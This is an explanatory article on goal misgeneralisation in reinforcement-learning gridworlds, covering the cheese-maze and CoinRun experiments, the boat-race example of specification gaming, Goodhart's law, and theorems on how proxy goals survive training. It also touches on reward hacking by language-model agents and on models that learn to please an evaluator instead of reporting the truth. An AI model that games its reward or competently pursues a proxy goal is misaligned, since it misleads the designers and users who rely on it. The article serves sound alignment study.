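# Gridworld agents that follow cues which predict reward in training but not in testing

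## Rewards, cues and goals in a gridworld

A gridworld is a simulated world of square cells in which a software agent moves one cell at a time, much like a piece on a chessboard. Suppose that the agent is a mouse in a maze and that it earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In every maze it meets during training, the cheese lies in the top right-hand corner. When training is over, the designers put the cheese somewhere else. The mouse can then do one of three things:

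- It walks to the cheese, as the designers hoped.
- It walks to the top right-hand corner, taking the turns of the maze as well as ever, and leaves the cheese where it is.
- It gets lost, and wanders about or stops dead without reaching either place.

Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for behaviour like the mouse's walk to the corner. The mouse can still navigate mazes well, but it uses that skill to get to the wrong place.

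Trained agents have followed cues that no longer predicted reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of Maze, a Procgen video game that generates a new layout for every level. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in a true gridworld, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training. They found that the standard training method could again produce agents that went to the corner.

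The corner is a cue, an observable feature that accompanies the reward in training but does not earn it. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal. As long as the cheese is always in the corner, both goals require the same moves.

### How an agent learns from reward

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in this case the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In each state the agent takes an action, usually a step up, down, left or right. The world then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A run from start to finish is called an episode. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of such worlds, none larger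 than ten cells by ten. In several of them the agent gains 50 points for entering a goal cell and by default loses one point per step, and no episode lasts longer than 100 steps.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. In an 8×8 maze from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One that takes fifteen steps has a return of −0.4, and one that never reaches it has a return of −20. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, so they maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about nine-tenths of its undiscounted value.

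A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In the experiments with trained agents, the policy is a neural network that takes an image or a coded map of the level and outputs a probability for each move. The network starts out moving more or less at random, and training adjusts it over millions of steps so that moves that led to high returns become more probable. The network's input includes no label identifying the cheese and no statement that reaching it is the goal, so any rule that earns high returns on the training mazes is sufficient.

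Most of the experiments use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's moves, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present state. Training makes a move more probable in a given state when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable when it turns out worse. The algorithm is called "proximal" because it discourages large changes to the policy, giving no extra credit for changing a move's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. Langosco and colleagues set that fraction at a fifth and trained most of their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Because the critic doesn't choose moves, the actor can come to follow one cue while the critic's estimates track another, as happened in CoinRun, a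 platform game.

A level is one layout, with its walls, objects and starting position. The training distribution determines how often each sort of level appears in training, and the test distribution determines how often it appears afterwards. If the two were the same, the mouse would always find its cheese in the corner, and nobody could tell from its behaviour which goal it had learned. Its behaviour can reveal the goal when the distribution shifts, but by then training is over. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training has finished, what a network does no longer depends on the objective that selected it. Putting the reward on the cheese in the new maze therefore doesn't make the mouse go towards it.

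### Wrong reward, wrong goal, lost ability

An agent can also go wrong because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, which is called reward misspecification. When the agent exploits the flaw, researchers call this specification gaming. To study it, Leike and colleagues gave each of their worlds a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. They call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same.

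The boat race is an example of a faulty reward function. The world is a 5×5 grid with a square track around a wall, and four tiles on the track carry arrows that point clockwise. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses one point for every step and earns three for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can instead step onto one arrow tile from the correct side, step off again and repeat. Each pair of moves earns three points and loses two, while the hidden score, which measures net progress round the track, stays at zero. An agent trained only on the visible reward learns to do this by itself.

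The mouse's reward function has no such flaw. It rewards cheese whether or not the cheese is in the corner, so the mouse has a robustness problem under Leike and colleagues' division. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish failures by the feedback that the agent received. The feedback is incorrect in specification gaming, while in goal misgeneralisation it is correct but several goals fit everything that happened in training. They also adopt an earlier scheme in which designers have wishes, turn them into a blueprint (the reward function), and get a system that behaves in a certain way. Misspecification is a mismatch between the wishes and the blueprint, and goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the blueprint and the behaviour.

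Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by checking how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. The boat that shuttles on and off one tile scores well, while the mouse in its empty corner scores badly. Watching the agent is not enough, because the mouse would also have walked to the corner if a careless designer had rewarded it for standing there, and the fault would then have been in the reward function.

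The mouse that gets lost has a different problem, a capability failure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a good gridworld example, in which language models, rather than networks trained on the task, steer the agent through Leike and colleagues' worlds. In one world, the agent has to get round lava to reach its goal, and the lava's position changes between versions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got round the lava in one layout. In another, it reasoned that it was in line with the safe gap when it was directly beneath a lava tile, and moved up. It was heading for the right place but had misjudged its own position. Such errors greatly reduced the reward. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both ended with strongly negative reward in this world, and a larger open model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, did even worse.

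Langosco and colleagues also drew the contrast in a 20×20 gridworld, where they generated paths by rule instead of training an agent. To represent goal misgeneralisation, they used the shortest path from a random start to the old goal, regardless of where the new goal was. To represent capability failure, they used the path of an agent that has memorised a single route. From an unfamiliar start, this agent moves at random for 50 steps, and follows the old route to its end only if it happens to cross it. The paths were made to check a formal test for goal-directed behaviour and are not evidence of how trained networks behave. They do show that a fixed training set-up can hide either fault. An agent trained only on one start and one goal may have learned the goal's location or just the sequence of steps, and moving the goal exposes a different weakness from moving the start.

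Unlike the other definitions, Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If a mouse could no longer get to the cheese even with a little extra tuning, they would count its trip to the corner as a capability failure.

### Why skill can make the outcome worse

An agent that keeps its skills can do worse than one that has lost them. Shah and colleagues give an example set in a three-dimensional world, not a grid. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. After training, the researchers replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong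 order. The agent followed it around the obstacles as skilfully as before and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1.

When the researchers instead flipped that agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It lost its ability completely, but it lost far less reward than an agent that follows the anti-expert, because it ran into penalties only by accident while the other goes directly to them.

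How much harm an agent with the wrong goal can do depends on which bad states its environment contains. In the cheese maze, the worst outcome is missing the cheese, though an aimless mouse may stumble on it while a mouse that settles in the corner will not. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can do harm only by accident. This is a claim about what is possible, and it requires that bad states be within reach and that the proxy goal lead to them. An experimenter who builds an anti-expert has arranged for both. Still, this possibility is the main reason the subject interests people who worry about much more capable AI systems.

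### Where the idea and the name came from

People raised this worry before anyone had demonstrated the problem. Langosco and colleagues trace it to informal public writing from 2016 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. That writing already used an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced humans who care about food and love and often have few children. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Christiano distinguished in 2018 between "benign" failures of generalisation, in which an agent stops being capable, and "malign" ones, in which it remains capable but pursues something unintended.

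Hubinger and colleagues gave the subject its first full set of terms in 2019. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches through possible networks for one that scores well on the base objective, such as expected return. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. This can happen through proxy alignment, where the network optimises a stand-in for the base objective.

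In one toy example, every door in the training mazes is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which on these mazes is the same function as a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects.

This was a thought experiment. Later in 2019, Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each proposed ways to turn it into a real experiment. Hubinger suggested mazes in which the marker at the exit moves after training. Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests, which requires keys. Keys would be scarce in training and plentiful in the test. Langosco and colleagues later built versions of both and released their results in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure", which Hubinger had used the year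 before.

Rohin Shah then proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation". Langosco and colleagues adopted it in the version they published in 2022, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and partly so that the field would not have two names for the same thing. Shah's paper with his DeepMind colleagues followed that year and extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a post for general readers, describes the problem as one where "the system competently pursues the wrong goal".

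### No inner search required

The definition changed between 2019 and 2022, along with the name. Hubinger and colleagues were writing about networks that search, and both 2022 teams dropped that condition. A mouse that goes to the corner counts whether it compares routes on an internal map or follows learned habits without a plan. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue one. It is enough that the behaviour in the new setting fits some unintended goal and does not fit the intended one.

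Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation, while Langosco and colleagues hold that the two are distinct. Langosco and colleagues seem to be right under the 2019 definitions, which allow for a mesa-optimiser whose objective matches the base objective everywhere. Such a system searches, but its goal has not misgeneralised. They do concede that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimisation, its misaligned form and goal misgeneralisation are the same thing.

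Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its outward behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Similarly, a recording of a mouse that runs past the cheese to an empty corner may be good evidence of a wrong goal in the behavioural sense, but it does not show that the network performs any search. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search internally.

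## How a correlated cue becomes a wrong goal

In the cheese maze, the cheese was always in the corner during training, but not in testing. The economist Charles Goodhart warned about relying on such correlations in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives exams as an example. Marks normally correlate with knowledge of the subject, but students with strong enough incentives may cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything.

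The same description may fit the mouse, with the corner as the measure and the cheese as the thing measured. Whether it does depends on why the corner stops predicting where the cheese is.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so selects states of the world in which M is high. They call it a Goodhart effect when this optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. They describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

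Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error. A regulator who picks the states with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for large positive errors, so G in those states tends to be lower than M suggests. If the goal and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a state that scores four points above average on the metric will, on average, be only two points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Selecting on M still helps here, though less than it seems to, but whether it helps depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak when the errors follow a bell curve. When enormous errors are more common than enormous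 values of the goal, however, a higher M can go with a lower G among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world out of the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The regulator may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may be different outside that range, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and its readings then no longer predict wind damage as they did in weaker winds. Statisticians call a form of this problem out-of-sample prediction.

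Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the grades on file changes the metric without teaching students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against a learned scoring model, gives a less blatant example. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a scoring model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

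The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward.

### Which variant fits the mouse

The corner and the cheese coincide because they share a cause, the designers' rule for generating levels, and not because the corner produces the cheese. Length and quality similarly coincide because informativeness contributes to both. This kind of cue therefore fits most naturally under the causal variant.

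The causal variant fits imperfectly because Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for cases in which an intervention breaks the relationship between metric and goal. If a regulator only overlooks a shared cause and selects on the metric, they class the failure as regressional or extremal. In the maze, nothing the mouse does breaks the relationship. However often it goes to the corner in training, the cheese will be there. The relationship breaks when the designers change the rule that generates the levels. This is a change in regime, so the extremal variant describes the outcome better. But it also matches the mechanism poorly, because in extremal Goodhart selection pressure moves the system into the new regime, while here the designers do.

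Regressional Goodhart plays a smaller part. If the cheese is nearly always in the corner, but not always, the corner is a noisy measure of where the cheese is, and a mouse that relies on it loses a little reward even in training. This does not explain the large loss afterwards. The adversarial variant does not apply, since nobody in the maze is working against the designers. That variant is closer to the boat race, where the agent exploited a flaw in the reward function.

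### Whether to call it Goodhart's law

In most discussions of Goodhart's law in machine learning, the designers choose a bad measure and the agent optimises it. Karwowski and colleagues studied this case systematically in several kinds of small world, including gridworlds from 2×2 to 14×14 cells. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make proxy rewards, some very close to the true one and some far from it. For each proxy, they computed the policies that result from optimising it with increasing strength, and recorded how much true reward each policy earned. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward earned reached a peak and then fell as optimisation of the proxy continued.

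The explanation is geometrical. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional space, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies along that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving towards higher proxy reward almost always raises the true reward as well, at first. Then the path meets a face of the solid and has to turn along it, and the new direction can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in toy worlds. It shows that the true reward can rise and then fall without a contrived reward function, but it isn't an estimate of how often human designers run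 into the problem.

The mouse's reward function, by contrast, is correct. If the proxy reward and the true reward rank all policies in the same order, the angle between them in Karwowski and colleagues' scheme is zero, and stronger optimisation cannot lower the true return in that world. By their measure, the mouse's training shows no Goodhart effect. The learner, rather than the designers, adopted a bad measure, in the sense that its policy heads for the corner.

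There is still a good case for using the name if the training process is treated as the optimiser, instead of the designers or the mouse. Training selects policies by their return on the training levels, which is only a measure of what the designers care about, the return on every level that the agent will meet. Over much of its range it is a decent measure, because a mouse that can't find its way through a maze will do badly everywhere. At the very top, it can't distinguish a mouse that goes to the corner from one that goes to the cheese, because both can have the same training return and opposite results afterwards. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* takes a similarly broad view and counts overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, as an instance of the law. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of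 goodhart's law*, add a causal argument, concluding that learning on a causal structure without taking it into account can separate the true goal from the metric being optimised.

The argument against treating the mouse's behaviour as a case of Goodhart's law rests on the word "causes" in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Students who cheat to get marks destroy the link between marks and knowledge, whereas the mouse's pursuit of the corner does not affect the link between corner and cheese. The two problems also call for different remedies. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping the optimisation before the true return starts to fall, and prove that it avoids the drop. Stopping the mouse's training early would make it worse at mazes, and there is no general reason to expect it to be more inclined to pursue cheese.

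Some failures involve both distribution shift and Goodhart's law. Karwowski and colleagues point out that a reward function learned from human feedback may be accurate on the situations in its training data and wrong on those that a policy brings about by optimising it. The reward function then fails outside its training distribution, as the mouse does, and optimisation causes the shift, as Goodhart's law requires.

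For the mouse, the name is a fair but loose description of the designers' mistake, which was to trust training return as a guide to performance on levels unlike the training levels. It is misleading as a description of the mechanism because it implies that the trouble comes from optimising too hard, while the mathematics below suggests the opposite.

### Levels that can tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set out to prove when a wrong goal can survive training. In their framework a goal is simply a reward function, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are two reward functions for the same maze, and one can ask how well any policy does by either of them. They sort levels into two classes:

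- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing, for some number C of zero or more, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and so are some mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Suppose a single corridor leads to the corner and the cheese lies halfway along it. A mouse heading for the corner runs over the cheese on the way, as early as any mouse could reach it. The mouse loses no reward by heading for the corner, so training on this level gives it no incentive to change.

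If the walls are removed and the cheese is in the middle of an open room that the mouse has to cross diagonally, the mouse has many equally short routes, because it can take its upward and sideways steps in any order. Only some of these routes pass over the cheese. The level counts as distinguishing because a mouse with the proxy goal of reaching the corner can take a shortest route there and miss the cheese, although another mouse with the same goal might happen to pick it up. This is why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

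The number C sets how much reward an agent must lose by following the proxy goal. If C is zero, every level falls into one of the two classes. With a larger C, some levels fall into neither, because following the proxy goal there loses some reward but less than C. An example would be a level where every mouse that goes to the corner still gets the cheese, but a few steps late.

The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently. They depend on whether a policy that follows the proxy goal loses true reward, because only such a loss can push training away from the proxy goal. It doesn't matter whether a mouse that goes to the cheese misses the corner, since reaching the corner earns no true reward.

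Training and deployment differ in how common the distinguishing levels are. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. The danger arises when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because training then hardly ever penalises the proxy goal and deployment nearly always does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains correct in the rare distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare situations, which would add reward misspecification to the problem.

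### A policy that passes training and fails afterwards

No real training run finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider every policy whose average return in training is within some small amount ε of the best possible, and treat any of them as a possible result. They also scale the rewards so that the return in a level always lies between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

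- Its average true return in training is within ε of the best possible.
- It is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment.
- Its average true return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

Such a policy can be built level by level because it observes which level it is in, so its behaviour in one level does not restrict its behaviour in another. In each distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than C of true return. At least one exists by definition. In every other level, it follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. The combined policy is therefore optimal for the proxy goal everywhere, including in deployment.

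In training, a share 1 − α of the levels is non-distinguishing. By definition, the policy is also optimal for the true goal in these levels, so it loses nothing. In the remaining share α, it loses at most 1, when it earns 0 and the best policy earns 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is greater than β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC.

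For example, suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training levels, that each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, and that a mouse that goes to the corner never gets the cheese when the cheese is elsewhere. The average returns are then as follows.

| | Training: cheese moved in 1 level of 100 | Deployment: cheese moved in half the levels | Deployment: cheese always moved |
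|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeker | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cheese-seeker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here α is 0.01, so the corner-seeker's reward in training is within 0.01 of the best policy's. If training can end with any policy that close to the best, it can end with the corner-seeker. When the cheese is always moved in testing, β is 1 and the corner-seeker loses all of the available reward.

That hundredth is also easy to overlook. A designer who tests a corner-seeker on 100 randomly chosen training levels has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing it succeed on all of them. With 300 levels, the chance falls to about 5%.

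The corner-seeker in this example survives training only because optimisation stopped short, so "optimising too hard" is the wrong diagnosis. As long as a few distinguishing levels occur in training, stronger optimisation counts against the corner-seeker, and designers who insisted on a policy within 0.001 of the best would have to reject it. This differs from the rise and fall in true return that Karwowski and colleagues found, where the fall happens because optimisation continues.

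Even perfect training return does not guarantee the right goal. Suppose the usual corner is at the top right, and the rare training levels only move the cheese to the left half of the maze. A mouse that goes to the cheese when it is in the left half, and to the corner when the cheese is in the right half, earns a return of 1.00 in training. But it will still go to the corner if the designers later put the cheese at the bottom right. Average training return depends only on the levels that training can produce, so it doesn't constrain behaviour in other levels. In theory, an alternative objective called minimax regret, which scores a policy by its worst levels instead of its average one, does constrain that behaviour.

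### When the cheese never leaves the corner

When one training level in 100 distinguishes the corner-seeker from the cheese-seeker, better training can pick up that weak signal. When α is exactly 0, there is no signal, because the cheese is in the corner of every training level and both mice average 1.00. The condition α ≤ ε then holds even when ε is 0, so a perfect optimiser could return either mouse. Adding a million more levels of the same kind would not help, because each would reward both mice equally.

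The general term for this is underspecification, where several solutions fit everything in training equally well but differ outside it. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "underspecified" differently, to describe maze environments whose layout is left open until a level fills it in.) Langosco and colleagues compare it to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the data may not be enough to identify the true one. A learner in the cheese maze faces a similar ambiguity even though it receives the true reward, because in training that reward is always in the corner.

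A paper from June 2026 turns this ambiguity into a general result. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, are mainly concerned with how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly when its developers can't check the answers. Along the way they prove a lemma that applies to any training environment, mazes included. It rests on these definitions:

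- An agent is a rule that supplies a policy for any distribution of situations. It is robustly capable, on some set of distributions and for some goal, if the policy it supplies is optimal for that goal in each of them.
- A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training distribution, both goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies.
- A second goal diverges substantially from the training goal if there is some distribution in which every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the training goal.

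Suppose a training method may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may output an agent that pursues the divergent goal in new situations. To prove this, take an agent that is robustly capable for the divergent goal in all distributions. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for the training goal throughout training, so it is one of the agents the method may output. In the distribution where the goals diverge, it competently pursues the divergent goal and performs very badly on the training goal.

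For the mouse, the training goal is the cheese, the divergent goal is the corner, and in the new distribution the cheese is never in the corner. The divergence is substantial in the required sense only if every optimal corner-seeker misses the cheese. If the corner gave reward only once and the episode continued, a mouse could visit the corner first and then go back for the cheese, losing only time. Such a level could still count as distinguishing under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, which requires only one optimal corner-seeker that does badly, such as a mouse that reaches the corner and stays there.

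Abdel Sadek and colleagues require every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in training to be optimal for the true goal. Friedl and colleagues also require the converse, so their condition on training is stricter too. The corridor with the cheese halfway along it meets the first condition but not the second, because a mouse that stops at the cheese acts optimally for the true goal but never reaches the corner. However, Friedl and colleagues' proof uses only the direction that the two definitions share, so the lemma would also hold for the corridor.

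They use the lemma to show that correct feedback does not guarantee honesty. In their example, developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies agree on all the training examples but disagree on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer's verdict has the same role as the corner in the maze.

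### Possible, not necessarily likely

Both results are about what training can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and does not model the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit equally well. The theorem would hold even for a training method that had never produced a corner-seeker.

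The proof above assumes so little that it applies, almost unchanged, to a third mouse, which goes to the cheese when the cheese is in the corner and otherwise turns in circles. This mouse's average return in the 99-in-100 training set is 0.99, the same as the corner-seeker's. It too can pass training and score nothing in deployment, but its failure would be a capability failure. Training return does not favour the corner-seeker over the circler, and it does not strongly favour the cheese-seeker over either. If trained agents turn out to be corner-seekers more often than circlers, something other than their training return must be responsible.

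The word "may" in the 2026 lemma describes the developers' ignorance and does not assign equal odds to the outcomes. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. A method could have a strong and reliable tendency to produce cheese-seekers, and the lemma would still apply if the developers had no way of knowing that. If they did know, the assumption of indifference would fail and the lemma would not apply. Since the lemma assumes that any agent with perfect training performance might come out, its conclusion that a bad one might come out is close to the premise. It is useful mostly because it makes clear that a designer has to attack one of two assumptions, either the ambiguity of the training environment or the indifference of the method.

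Langosco and colleagues reach a compatible view without a theorem. They suggest two conditions are necessary for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, rather than just memorise a route. There must also be a proxy goal that is correlated with the true goal in training but not in the test. They consider both conditions weak, because nearly every realistic task needs varied training and most complex environments contain many proxies. But they call them "by no means sufficient", since even when both hold, an agent may still learn the true goal. They think which goal it learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm.

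## Place and direction as cues

In several of the main experiments, the reward was in the same place or direction throughout training. Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known one in CoinRun, a platform game, and then looked for the goal the agent had learned instead of the intended one.

### A coin at the end of the level

The agent starts each CoinRun level on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. The game generates a new layout for every level, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one series of jumps. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall, and trained the agent with PPO from screen pixels. For the test, they put the coin at a random spot the agent could reach.

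In the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random seeds. This behaviour became much rarer when they moved the coin in even 2% of the training levels.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin may lie on the way to the end of the level. To measure this effect, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would have captured an invisible coin. The share of runs in which it would have missed the coin is the baseline. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

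Langosco and colleagues do not explain this gap. The most likely reason is that seeing the coin attracts the agent a little. Every successful training run ended at a coin, so the network could have learned to associate some of its moves with one. A coin in an unfamiliar place may also make the agent stall or die more often. That would lower the count too, because a run counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

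### Right, wall or coin

The test with the moved coin rules out "reach the coin" as a full description of what the agent learned, but it leaves at least two others. The agent may have learned to move right, or it may have learned to reach the tall wall beside which the coin always lay. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The three candidate goals call for different behaviour there:

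| Goal | Coin beside the end wall | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, end wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs on through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and ran through it every time. This is good evidence that the agent learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, at least in its actor, which chooses the moves.

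Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates of future reward over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but such maps are hard to interpret, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the coin may still have had some influence.

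In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An agent that followed the critic's estimate would have stayed there or turned back, but the actor kept going. So although the designers rewarded reaching the coin, the critic assigned a high value to the coin's usual location, and the actor learned to move in a particular direction. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

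### Why a correct critic would not be enough

A better critic would not necessarily fix the actor, even though training scores the actor's moves against the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic had learned to track the coin perfectly. The coin is still at the right-hand end of every training level, so moves to the right still tend to turn out well and training still makes them more probable. The actor gets a score for each move without the reason for it, and a policy of moving right fits nearly all the scores. After training, the critic no longer affects what the agent does. If the coin then lay behind the agent, the critic's estimate could fall with every step while the actor kept moving right.

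Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true values. A designer who checks only the critic may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the agent.

The actor and critic have different jobs, which may be why they come to rely on different features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part to act well, but knowing how many parts are left also helps it predict future reward. Similarly, an actor that runs right in CoinRun mainly needs to see the next obstacle, while a critic benefits from any sign that the end is near, especially the wall.

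Garcin and colleagues measured how the actor and critic specialise in PPO agents trained on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun and Maze. When the two had separate networks, the actor's internal features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than shared features did, and the critic's carried 35% more. The actor's features also carried more information about the action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried less. These results make the mismatch in CoinRun less surprising but do not fully explain it, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their layers and separated only near the output, and because the measurements do not show which cue either one will rely on.

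### The cheese in the upper right corner

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, the mouse ignored the cheese in testing and went to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been in training. Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese at a random spot, so only the training levels departed from the game's usual rule.

A direction alone can't explain the mouse's behaviour in these mazes. They have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the mouse to the corner, and it often runs down or to the left. A mouse that only moved up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The agent must have learned something closer to a place, though "upper right corner" may not describe it exactly. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so a mouse that headed for the far end of the maze would behave in much the same way.

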